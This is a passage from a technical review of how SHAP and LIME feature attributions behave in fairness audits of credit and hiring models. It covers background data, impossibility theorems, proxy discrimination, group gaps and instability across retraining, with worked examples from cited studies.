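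Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index an attribution because it correlates with features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect a model's hidden dependence on an excluded sensitive feature, but acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find such proxies. An auditor who tries this should check what the software calculates, because some software can report zero for race even when the model relies on a proxy. According to Kumar and colleagues, one version of SHAP for decision trees estimates conditional expectations from the training cases in each branch, but it can't assign an attribution to a variable that the trees don't contain.

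### Background data and the comparison it makes

Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from a set of reference cases called the background data. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in that set, so every SHAP explanation is a comparison with the people in it. The table shows the attributions for the applicant from the earlier example, whose proxy and race are both 1, against four backgrounds, and race gets zero in all of them.

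| Background data | Average score | Attribution to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Applicants whose race is 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Applicants whose race is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Approved applicants | 1 | 0 |

All four attributions are correct. The last is zero because the applicant matches approved applicants on every feature the model uses. For a rejected applicant, whose proxy is 0, the attribution is −0.5 when compared with all applicants and −1 when compared with approved ones.

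Merrick and Taly show the same effect with real loans. Their model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which meant rejection. When the borrower was compared with all applications, where the average risk was 0.14, recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applications, where the average was 0.05, recently opened accounts received 0.11, credit score and income 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. A borrower who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that three standard lending criteria played no part. The comparison with accepted applications is more useful to someone who wants to know why others got a loan.

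A background in which one group dominates can hide discrimination against the other. Suppose the moving company's model hires only men who are good at lifting. For such a man, interventional SHAP gives lifting 0.45 and sex only 0.05, although the model rejects every woman. Because 90 percent of the background applicants are men, replacing this applicant's sex with a random background applicant's rarely changes the model's decision. If the background gives equal weight to all four combinations of sex and lifting ability, each feature gets 0.375.

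Some methods replace the background data with a single reference case, such as a person with average values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of background data has negligible impact when the candidate datasets have similar distributions. This is reasonable for a choice between the training data and all the data, but it doesn't cover a choice between all applicants and approved applicants, because those groups differ by design.

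Even with the right population, a small sample adds noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and people with different samples of 100 background cases, a common size in the software's tutorials. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between runs. On two small datasets it rarely changed. (Retraining the model is a further source of variation.)

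Summarising the background as a few cluster centres made the runs agree more closely but changed the attributions, so stable attributions can still be for the wrong comparison. With a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed from those for the full background by more than the study's threshold in 89 percent of comparisons for cluster centres and 6 percent for random samples.

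An auditor can measure the sampling noise with an ordinary confidence interval, because an interventional attribution is the average of the attributions against each background case separately, as Merrick and Taly proved. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, 100 background cases gave the hour of day an attribution of −10, with a 95 percent interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. The small average was misleading, because the hour had the largest attribution in over 60 percent of the separate comparisons, but its positive and negative values cancelled out.

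### What an attribution reveals about the model near one case

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if something about the applicant changed. A rejected applicant might read a negative attribution to income as a sign that earning more would help, and an auditor might read a zero as a sign that income doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

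They set the problem up as a hypothesis test about the model's behaviour near one case. For example, the null hypothesis might be that changing an applicant's income by up to 5,000 leaves the score as it is, and the alternative that some such change moves the score by at least a given amount. Another pair is that the score rises with income near this applicant, or that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and has to choose. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

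specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss, which ignores the model entirely, already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average, and when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both requirements.
- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the background data lie outside the range of interest.
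- The class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a score depends only on income, and an applicant who earns 50,000 scores 0.6. The attribution to income is then 0.6 minus the average score in the background data.

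| Score for incomes between 45,000 and 55,000 | Average background score | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Constant at 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rises steeply through 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rises steeply through 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A flexible model can take any shape outside this range, so an attribution of either zero or 0.3 is compatible with both a constant score and a steep one within it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that a model exists for every combination of local behaviour and attribution.

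This is a worst-case result, and trained models may behave better. The paper gives two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. In a very simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which way to change a feature and which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and a version of LIME that, unlike the default, sampled only near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, though they also failed in many experiments.

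In bias audits, the theorem applies to inputs such as age, income and credit score. It doesn't cover a yes-or-no input, such as sex in the moving company's model, because it requires a feature with more than a few values. Other results have fewer restrictions on the type of model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature relevant to a prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

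Running the model directly avoids the problem. The hypotheses concern the model's output for slightly altered versions of the applicant, and anyone who can run the model can create those versions and record the output. The background data, which caused the ambiguity, play no part. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries n random values of the feature within a range δ and rejects the null hypothesis if any of them changes the output enough. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, and the change worth detecting is ε, the test never gives a false alarm and has

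sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

A sensitivity of 90 percent takes 22 runs of the model when ε is 5 percent of the largest possible change, Lδ. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs in the paper's example. SHAP also takes many runs, up to 50,000 for each explanation in the paper's calculations for tabular data, which used 100 background cases and 500 sets of features. For the applicant whose proxy and race are both 1, one extra run with race set to 0 shows that race makes no difference to the score.

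### Attributions as facts about the data or about causes

A model's attributions describe the model, but researchers often report them as findings about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 percent drew conclusions about the data, such as which smartphone features customers prefer.

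Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. Even with a simple linear relationship, independent features and an accurate model, the attributions often had the wrong sign or ranked the features wrongly, and the results worsened as the number of features grew. SHAP can give the wrong sign because its formula for linear models compares each feature's value with the average. In the lender's model above, an applicant who earns 30,000 gets an attribution of −0.04 for income because 30,000 is below average, even though higher income always raises the score. Dividing each attribution by the feature value's distance from its average improved the match with the true effects, but Ragodos and colleagues conclude that attributions should only suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

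Causal readings go wrong in a similar way. Janzing and colleagues call a model's inputs causes of its output, but they mean only that changing the value entered into the software changes the result. If postcode gets a SHAP value of −0.08, a different postcode on the form might have produced a higher score, but it doesn't follow that moving house would make the applicant more likely to repay.

Introducing real causal assumptions changes the attributions. Kumar and colleagues discuss a variant of conditional SHAP by Frye and co-authors that uses only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. If race influences the proxy, for instance through segregated housing, race always comes first and gets 0.3 of the 0.5, leaving 0.2 for the proxy. The same model and data gave race 0 and 0.15 earlier. Popoola and Sheppard note more generally that observational data cannot establish whether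 explanations are fair without causal assumptions.

The data may also leave out people whom an earlier stage of the process discouraged. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) simulated 2,000 job seekers, and 63 percent of one gender group applied, compared with 23 percent of the other. They studied plots of how a model's output varies with each input and left SHAP to future work, but a SHAP background made up of applicants would also omit the people who did not apply. It could help explain how the model scored the applicants, but not why so few people in the second group applied.

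## Attribution to a protected attribute compared with disparity in outcomes

A lender's model can select racial groups at very different rates even when SHAP gives race almost no weight. In the previous section's proxy example, race got no interventional attribution although the groups' selection rates were far apart. A model with a large attribution to race can also select both groups at the same rate. Small attributions to race therefore don't establish demographic parity, although Papanikou and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Jain and co-authors that defines it by small average attributions to the protected attribute.

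### Three models of the same data

Zhang and colleagues illustrate adversarial debiasing with artificial data that show both failures. Each person belongs to group r, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A hidden quantity, which we can think of as ability, follows a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. The model's inputs are r and a test score u, which is ability plus random noise of variance 1. It predicts whether w, a second noisy measurement of ability, is above zero, which is true for 76 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0.

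Three models give each person a score in log-odds, so that a score above zero means a predicted chance above one half:

- **Model A**, an ordinary logistic regression on both inputs: 0.7u + 0.7r
- **Model B**, a logistic regression without r: about 0.75u + 0.3
- **Model C**, trained against an adversary for demographic parity: 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6

Zhang and colleagues report the formulas for A and C. They give no formula for a model without r, so the one for B is calculated here from their recipe. Over both groups together, u and w each have a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is 1.25. The expected value of w therefore rises by 1.25/2.25 = 0.56 for each point of u, and w varies around that line with a standard deviation of 1.25. The chance that w is above zero then roughly follows a normal curve with a slope in u of about 0.445. A logistic curve matches a normal one when its slope is about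 1.7 times as large, so the logistic slope for B is roughly 0.75. The same conversion reproduces the 0.7 in model A.

In a linear model, interventional SHAP multiplies each feature's coefficient by the person's value for that feature minus the average value. The average of r is 0.5, so in model A everyone in group 1 gets +0.35 for r and everyone in group 0 gets −0.35, a difference of 0.7. The table gives the differences (group 1 minus group 0) for all three models, and the selection rates if everyone with a score above zero is selected.

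| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average attribution to r | 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Difference in average attribution to u | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Gap in mean score | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Selection rate, group 0 | 50% | 61% | 76% |
| Selection rate, group 1 | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| Impact ratio | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1 |

An auditor who looked only at the attribution to r would clear model B, although its impact ratio is below four-fifths, and would flag model C, which selects both groups at the same rate. Model C uses r to offset the advantage that u gives to group 1. The negative sign of the attribution hints at this, but many summaries report only the size. The average size of r's attribution is 0.35 in model A and 0.30 in model C, so the two models look similar even though model A has the largest gap and model C has none.

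Model C fails the fairness criterion of equal opportunity, because among people whose outcome is positive it selects about 89 percent of group 0 and 83 percent of group 1. Some people would also object to any direct use of r. An attribution of −0.6 supports only the objection to using r directly.

Conditional SHAP does somewhat better. If the auditor includes r as an extra column when explaining model B, the differences in attribution to r are about 1.0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.3 for C. Model B no longer looks unbiased, but C still looks biased.

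The inference is sound in one situation. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove that if a linear model's inputs are independent of one another, the attribution to the protected attribute is zero for everyone exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. However, independence rules out proxies, which are usually the reason for the audit.

They also show that, without independence, SHAP can miss a large disparity in outcomes. Suppose an input x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, a person's group is x squared (1 or 4), and the score is x. Both versions of SHAP give the group an attribution of zero for every person, because the model doesn't use the group and knowing it doesn't change the expected score. Yet with a cut-off of 1.5, the model would select half of group 4 and nobody from group 1.

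### The same mismatch in census data

In *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult census data, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in its output when a person's sex was switched. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the new network made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98 percent of the test cases, and the gap in positive rates between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new network relied instead on marital status and on a column called "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". Dimanov and co-authors had already shown that a developer can suppress an attribution in this way without much effect on predictions.

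Begley and colleagues also built a real counterpart to model C by using adversarial debiasing to train a correction to the original network. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other inputs, so the gap nearly disappeared even though the model still used sex.

*FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a tool that checks models for bias inside a programmer's code editor. On the Adult dataset, race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564. The tool trains its own neural network on the user's data, so these figures describe that network and not a model in use.

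Papanikou and colleagues made the comparison more systematically. They trained a random forest on each of three census datasets: Adult, 2023 data from California, and 2023 data from Louisiana. They then explained predictions for 100 people in each group and outcome category (50 in Louisiana) and compared the average attribution to sex for men and women. The attributions in this table are for people the model predicted to be high earners.

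| | Gap in positive rates, men minus women | SHAP difference for sex | LIME difference for sex | Gap after removing sex from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.064 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.129 |

SHAP's difference for Adult was less than a fifth of its difference for California, although Adult had the larger gap in outcomes. LIME's differences were in the same order as the gaps in outcomes, for race as well, but three datasets are too few to show that LIME is reliable. SHAP did worse on race. In California its difference was zero, while the model predicted high earnings for White people 13.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. In Adult and Louisiana its differences had opposite signs (−0.092 and 0.085), although White people had the higher positive rate in both.

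Part of the problem may be that Papanikou and colleagues, to match demographic parity, explained only positive predictions, which left out the model's reasons for rejecting everyone else. An auditor who used the same procedure on the moving company in the previous section, which hires every man and no women, would explain no predictions for women.

The last column of the table is the clearest evidence against the inference. Removing sex makes its interventional attribution zero, but all three retrained models still favoured men. The attributions to marital status and relationship rose, as Begley and colleagues also found. Removing race from the Adult model slightly widened its racial gap, from 0.099 to 0.102.

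Papanikou and colleagues take a more favourable view of their results, concluding that explanations show signs of unfairness similar to those in the outcomes and that auditors can trust them to some extent if they are careful about each step. With LIME, the attribution to sex was negative for women and positive for men in all three datasets. On the COMPAS data, where the model made fewer favourable predictions for men and for African Americans, those groups had the negative attributions. They also checked the rankings by replacing the top features with their average values, which lowered the predicted probabilities faster than replacing features at random.

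The ranking check shows that the features matter to the model, but not how much each contributes to a gap between groups. The agreement in direction is real but limited evidence, because every model in the study favoured one group. The study therefore can't show whether a fair model's explanations would have looked different, and the example of model C suggests that they might not.

### Averaging local explanations by group

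The usual ways of combining individual explanations into a figure for each group lose different information. Averaging absolute values measures how strongly an input affects predictions but loses the direction of the effect. When Papanikou and colleagues averaged absolute LIME values on the Adult dataset, sex had almost the same average for men and women. When they kept the signs, the average for women was negative.

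In Model A, the attribution to r is +0.35 for everyone in group 1 and −0.35 for everyone in group 0, so the average absolute attribution is 0.35 in both groups. An auditor comparing these averages would see no difference between the groups, even though Model A treats them less equally than the other models do.

Signed averages have the opposite weakness. If an input helps half of a group and harms the other half equally, its average attribution is zero. In the example from Mougan and colleagues, every attribution to x is large, but the average is zero in both groups. Plotting all the attributions for each group avoids both problems, but the reader then has to interpret a plot instead of a number.

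### Splitting a measured gap among the inputs

Signed SHAP averages do have a sound use in an audit. One person's attributions add up to that person's score minus the background average. Averaging over each group and then subtracting one group from the other removes the background average, which leaves

mean score of group a − mean score of group b = Σ (average attribution to input i in group a − average attribution to input i in group b)

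where the sum runs over all the inputs. In the table for the three models, the rows for r and u add up to the gap in mean score: 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for A, 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 for B, and −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 for C. LIME offers no such guarantee, because its attributions don't have to add up to the prediction.

The auditor could have found the total by averaging the scores, so SHAP adds only the split. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, Lundberg's tutorial in the SHAP documentation, tests whether the split points to the cause of a gap. It uses 10,000 simulated loan customers whose true risk of default doesn't depend on sex, and a model that predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When Lundberg made the data understate women's incomes, women's predicted risk rose above men's, and the split assigned the gap to reported income. When the data left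 out some of women's late payments, women's predicted risk fell below men's, and the split assigned that gap to late payments.

Errors in the outcomes used for training were harder to trace. When Lundberg made women's defaults less likely to be recorded, no gap appeared, because none of the four inputs carried information about sex. After Lundberg added a shopping score correlated with sex, a gap appeared, and the split assigned it to that score, which contained no error. In another simulation, this effect and an understatement of women's job histories cancelled out, so the average scores were equal. The split showed both effects, which matters to individuals because a woman who had never shopped at the store got a worse score than she should have, even though women as a group did not.

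Lundberg could separate the two errors by adding sex to the model. The shopping score's share of the gap moved to sex, while job history's share stayed where it was, which correctly pointed to an error in the recorded defaults. This inference works in a simulation where men and women are known to default equally often. In real data, a true difference in default rates that the other inputs didn't capture would also shift part of the gap to sex. Lundberg acknowledges in the tutorial that splitting the gap by input also can't distinguish understated incomes from incomes that really are lower, since reported income accounts for the gap in both cases. An auditor would have to check the incomes against another source, such as payroll records.

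Begley and colleagues arrive at the same subtraction in a different way. They change the payoff in the Shapley formula so that the attributions add up to the gap in average predicted probability. A developer can't make this total smaller without making the model's average predictions more equal, which protects the total, but not the individual shares, from the kind of manipulation described above. When they suppressed the influence of sex, its share of the gap fell to zero, the shares of marital status and relationship rose, and the total hardly changed. An auditor can therefore rely on the total more than on any one share, especially if the developer knew how the audit would work.

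A gap in mean score also differs from a gap in decisions, which depends on the cut-off. Model B's mean scores differ by 0.75 at any cut-off. If its owner selects everyone with a predicted chance above 50 percent, the impact ratio is 0.73. If the owner raises the cut-off to 80 percent, the model selects about 15 percent of group 0 and 38 percent of group 1, and the ratio falls to 0.41. The total that Begley and colleagues split equals the gap in selection rates only if the model makes each decision at random with its predicted probability, which few lenders or employers would do. One remedy is to explain the decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the score. The attributions averaged by group then add up to the gap in selection rates at that cut-off.

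Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, divide the gap in decisions between groups among the model's features, at many cut-offs. On COMPAS data, a random forest that didn't use race as an input wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Age category contributed most to this gap. Of the defendants under 25, 70 percent were black and 66 percent had reoffended, compared with 42 percent and 24 percent of those over 45. The gap nearly disappeared at a cut-off of 0.8, though the model would then probably miss more of the people who do reoffend. They measure each feature's contribution by retraining the model on every subset of features, which means about a thousand models for ten features. Someone who can only query a finished system can't do this, and the result describes the training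 procedure more than the particular model in use.

Splitting a gap in error rates requires knowing the true outcomes. Begley and colleagues compare people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay, and split the gap within that set. A lender that doesn't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid can therefore split the gap in approvals but not the gap in true positive rates.

The shares can help in choosing a remedy. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe two inputs that both widen a gap in acceptance rates between men and women. Income raises both groups' rates, but men's by more, so reducing its influence would close the gap by lowering everyone's rate. Marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, so reducing its influence would raise women's rate. This difference is visible only when each share is split into its effects on men and on women.

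Researchers don't always agree on how much each feature contributes to a disparity. Begley and colleagues and Pelegrina and colleagues both found that marital status contributed heavily to the gap that disadvantages women in the Adult dataset. Using the same dataset, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues found that marital status penalised men under most of the formulas they tried. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. For example, Begley and colleagues filled in missing features with other people's values, while Pelegrina and colleagues retrained the model without those features.

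Even an agreed split of the gap by feature ignores possible causal relations between features, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. The paper describes an alternative that assigns the gap to causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. For instance, if women work fewer paid hours because they do more of the childcare, a split by feature would show only the hours. The alternative could show the path, but someone would first have to choose the causal assumptions.

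### The "equal treatment" test

Because effects in opposite directions can cancel out, Mougan and colleagues propose comparing the attributions themselves between groups. They say that a model treats groups equally if its attributions are statistically independent of the protected attribute. The test has three steps:

1. Train the model on one third of the data, unless it already exists.
2. Calculate SHAP values for another third, and train a second model, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from them. The inspector doesn't see the attribution to the protected attribute.
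3. Measure how well the inspector does on the last third, using AUROC. This is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

If the AUROC is significantly different from 0.5, the model fails the test. Passing is harder than satisfying demographic parity. A score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant, so if the attributions are independent of group, the scores must be too. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a hiring model adds an interview mark to a written test mark, and one group does better in interviews while the other does better in written tests by the same amount. The two groups can have identical distributions of total scores, but their attributions will differ.

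In simulations with 10,000 people, the inspector's AUROC rose with the correlation between an input and the protected attribute when the outcome depended on that input. When it didn't, the AUROC stayed near 0.5, whereas an inspector trained on the raw inputs gave a false positive. This is an advantage over searching the data for proxies, because a proxy that the model ignores does no harm. On US census data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better from the attributions than from the predictions, and education was the input most informative about race. The attributions should give a higher AUROC, since they contain all the information in the prediction and more.

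It is less clear what a failed test means. Ferrara (2026), one of the test's inventors, argues in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that an inspector with better than chance accuracy proves that the model treats groups differently, even if the outcomes are equal. The hiring model above is a counterexample on any ordinary understanding of treatment, because it adds the same two marks in the same way for everyone, and only the applicants' strengths differ. A linear model will fail the test if any input it uses is distributed differently between groups.

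In each of the three models at the start of the section, the attribution to u is u on a different scale, so the inspector gets the same AUROC of about 0.69 for all three. An auditor can learn from this test that u differs between the groups and that every model uses it, but not that one model has a large gap in selection rates and another has none.

*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, uses the same idea more modestly. It compares patients with the same true diagnosis and measures what proportion of the differences in attribution between groups cancels out in the total. The paper treats this proportion as a diagnostic rather than a fairness criterion, which seems right. A simplified version for the toy data would show complete cancellation in model C and none in model A, which has by far the larger gap in outcomes.

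### Finding the decisions that group membership changed

Rejected applicants usually want to know whether their own result would have been different if they had belonged to another group. A gap in outcomes between groups doesn't answer this, but attributions seem like they might. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tested whether they do. Barach trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset to stand in for a hiring system, treating high income as advancing to the next stage. The inputs included sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over.

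To test each decision, Barach set the three protected attributes to the values of the advantaged groups, left everything else unchanged and ran the model again. The decision changed in 8.0 percent of cases. In 0.9 percent of cases, the model had originally rejected someone it would have advanced with the changed attributes, and in the remaining 7 percent or so, it had advanced someone it would have rejected.

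Barach then checked how well different measures could identify the changed decisions. The protected attributes' share of total absolute attribution had an AUROC of 0.265, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC was 0.672 for membership in a disadvantaged group, 0.883 for closeness to the cut-off, and 0.963 for the size of the change in score when the model ran again.

The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because the same rerun of the model defines which decisions count as changed. The failure of the attribution share is more informative. The share does not reflect how close a person is to the cut-off. Suppose applicants need 50 points to advance. One scores 20, with 10 points lost to protected attributes and 5 to everything else. The protected share is two-thirds, but restoring the 10 points would leave the applicant far short. Another scores 45, with 10 points lost to protected attributes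 and a total of 40 points gained or lost through other inputs. The protected share is only a fifth, but restoring the 10 points would lift the applicant above the cut-off. In Adult, where the model advanced only 13 percent of people, those near the cut-off probably had large contributions from education and working hours, which would explain why the share did worse than chance.

Rerunning the model is a considerable help to reviewers with limited time. Reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest changes in score would find 55 percent of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6 percent for a random sample of the same size. The advantage shrinks as more decisions are reviewed, and finding 90 percent of these people would require reviewing more than half of all decisions. Barach trained the models in the study, so the figures for a commercial hiring system could be quite different.

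Like attribution to the protected attribute, the method also misses disparities that arise through correlated features. When Barach reversed every changed decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below four-fifths, because education and working hours are correlated with sex. In the toy data, switching r to 1 would reverse the rejection of 26 percent of group 0 under model A. It would change nobody's result under model B, although that model selects 61 percent of one group and 84 percent of the other.

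## How stable attributions are across retraining, correlated features and tools

Lenders and employers regularly retrain their models, often on nearly the same data. If two inputs are strongly correlated, retraining can reverse their order of importance while the model's accuracy and most of its decisions stay the same. A finding such as "postcode matters more than income" may then hold for one version of a model but not the next. It can also depend on which explanation method the auditor chose.

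### How equally accurate models can rank inputs in opposite orders

Suppose a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and reverse the debt ratio so that higher is better. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.85 and predict repayment equally well, these two models are equally accurate:

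- **Model 1:** 0.6 × income + 0.4 × debt ratio
- **Model 2:** 0.4 × income + 0.6 × debt ratio

The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.994. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and the lender approves the top half of applicants, the models give different decisions for fewer than 4 percent of them. Yet the average absolute SHAP value in Model 1 is 0.48 for income and 0.32 for the debt ratio. These values are reversed in Model 2, and both sets of attributions are correct. The lender can tell which model is better only from applicants who do well on one input and badly on the other. When the inputs are strongly correlated, there are few such applicants, so chance has a large influence on which model the lender gets.

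*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The first tree splits on whichever of two correlated inputs predicts slightly better in its random sample. Later trees gain less from splitting on the other input, because the first input has already explained most of what the two share. In a simplified model, the first input gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is their correlation. That is 5.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.9, although the ratio in simulations was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

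XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, produces the same model every time it is trained on the same data without random sampling. Its feature rankings can still change when the training data change. Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling and trained 50 models on different 80 percent subsets of one dataset, and the rankings of 45 pairs of features were unstable.

### The impossibility theorem

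Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a given model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

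In the example of the two credit models, no complete ranking of the inputs can be both stable and faithful. A complete ranking has to place either income or the debt ratio higher, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. Ranking income higher is unfaithful to Model 2, where the debt ratio has the larger attribution, and the reverse order is unfaithful to Model 1, where income does.

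The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. It needs only one assumption, that training can produce models with both orders. Once we grant this, the theorem follows almost immediately, so its practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. It does hold for interchangeable features, meaning that swapping them would leave the distribution of the data unchanged and that the training procedure treats them alike. Each order then has a probability of one half. Conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem, because swapping two interchangeable features swaps their conditional attributions too. (The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a separate result, about what attributions reveal within a single model.)

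### What the theorem means for a proxy audit

Suppose one of two interchangeable inputs is a proxy such as postcode, and an auditor flags the model if SHAP ranks the proxy above the other input. A corollary of the theorem implies that the auditor flags the model with probability close to one half, and that audits of two separately trained models give opposite results about half the time.

The random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, changes how much the model relies on the protected attribute. It is therefore misleading for Caraker and colleagues to add that the conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. Two auditors who examine the same trained model will get the same SHAP ranking, apart from sampling noise, and it will be right for that model. The finding becomes unreliable when someone applies it to a retrained version or to the lender's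 modelling in general.

The corollary also depends on the auditor's rule. If the debt ratio in the example were a proxy, a rule that flags any proxy with an average attribution above 0.2 would flag both models.

### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and compared how SHAP ranked the two features in each pair with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10 percent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the features in the opposite order to the majority. By this definition, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable.

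A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair that matters little to the predictions, so the 68 percent figure does not mean that 68 percent of rankings are coin flips. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, which helps to explain why the rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. But using so few models also produces false alarms. They calculate that a pair that reverses in only 5 percent of models has a 7.5 percent chance of being counted as unstable. If such pairs were independent, a dataset with 30 of them would have about a 90 percent chance of counting as unstable.

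The odds are near even only if the two features are also similarly important. The table shows how often two retrained models ranked two features in different orders in simulated data, where the features' true effects were around 1.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.1 | By 0.2 | By 0.5 | By 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 53% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 44% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
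| 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |

In a finer experiment in the same paper, the disagreements had already stopped at a difference in importance of 0.2, which contradicts the row for 0.9. It is therefore uncertain how large the difference must be to prevent disagreements at high correlations.

Real data show the same general pattern. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48 percent of comparisons, while two features with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance did so in 2 percent. Caraker and colleagues open with the example of income and debt-to-income ratio and suggest that either could rank first about half the time, but in their simulated credit data the two swapped ranks only 8 percent of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. They found no unstable pairs in 32,581 real loans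 from Lending Club, an American online lender, where age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but age contributed about three times as much.

Explanations for individuals can change more than overall rankings do. In another simulation, the researchers split income into five correlated parts, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection depended on which model the lender used.

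Some of the measured instability comes from the testing procedure. In the main breast cancer experiment, each model had its own test set, and 162 of 435 pairs were unstable. When the explanations covered the same people for every model, the number fell to 102. For neural networks, retraining caused far more instability than the SHAP sampling noise described earlier. Across 20 networks, 380 pairs were unstable, compared with 47 for a single network when only the background data changed.

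*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the top of the feature ranking, the part most audits report, across 190 pairs of retrained models. It scores each pair's lists of the five most important features by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. Two lists with three features in common would score 0.43. The average score was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model and 0.38 for a neural network. Among the tree models, much of the instability was in the order of features that hardly mattered.

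### Models of different types

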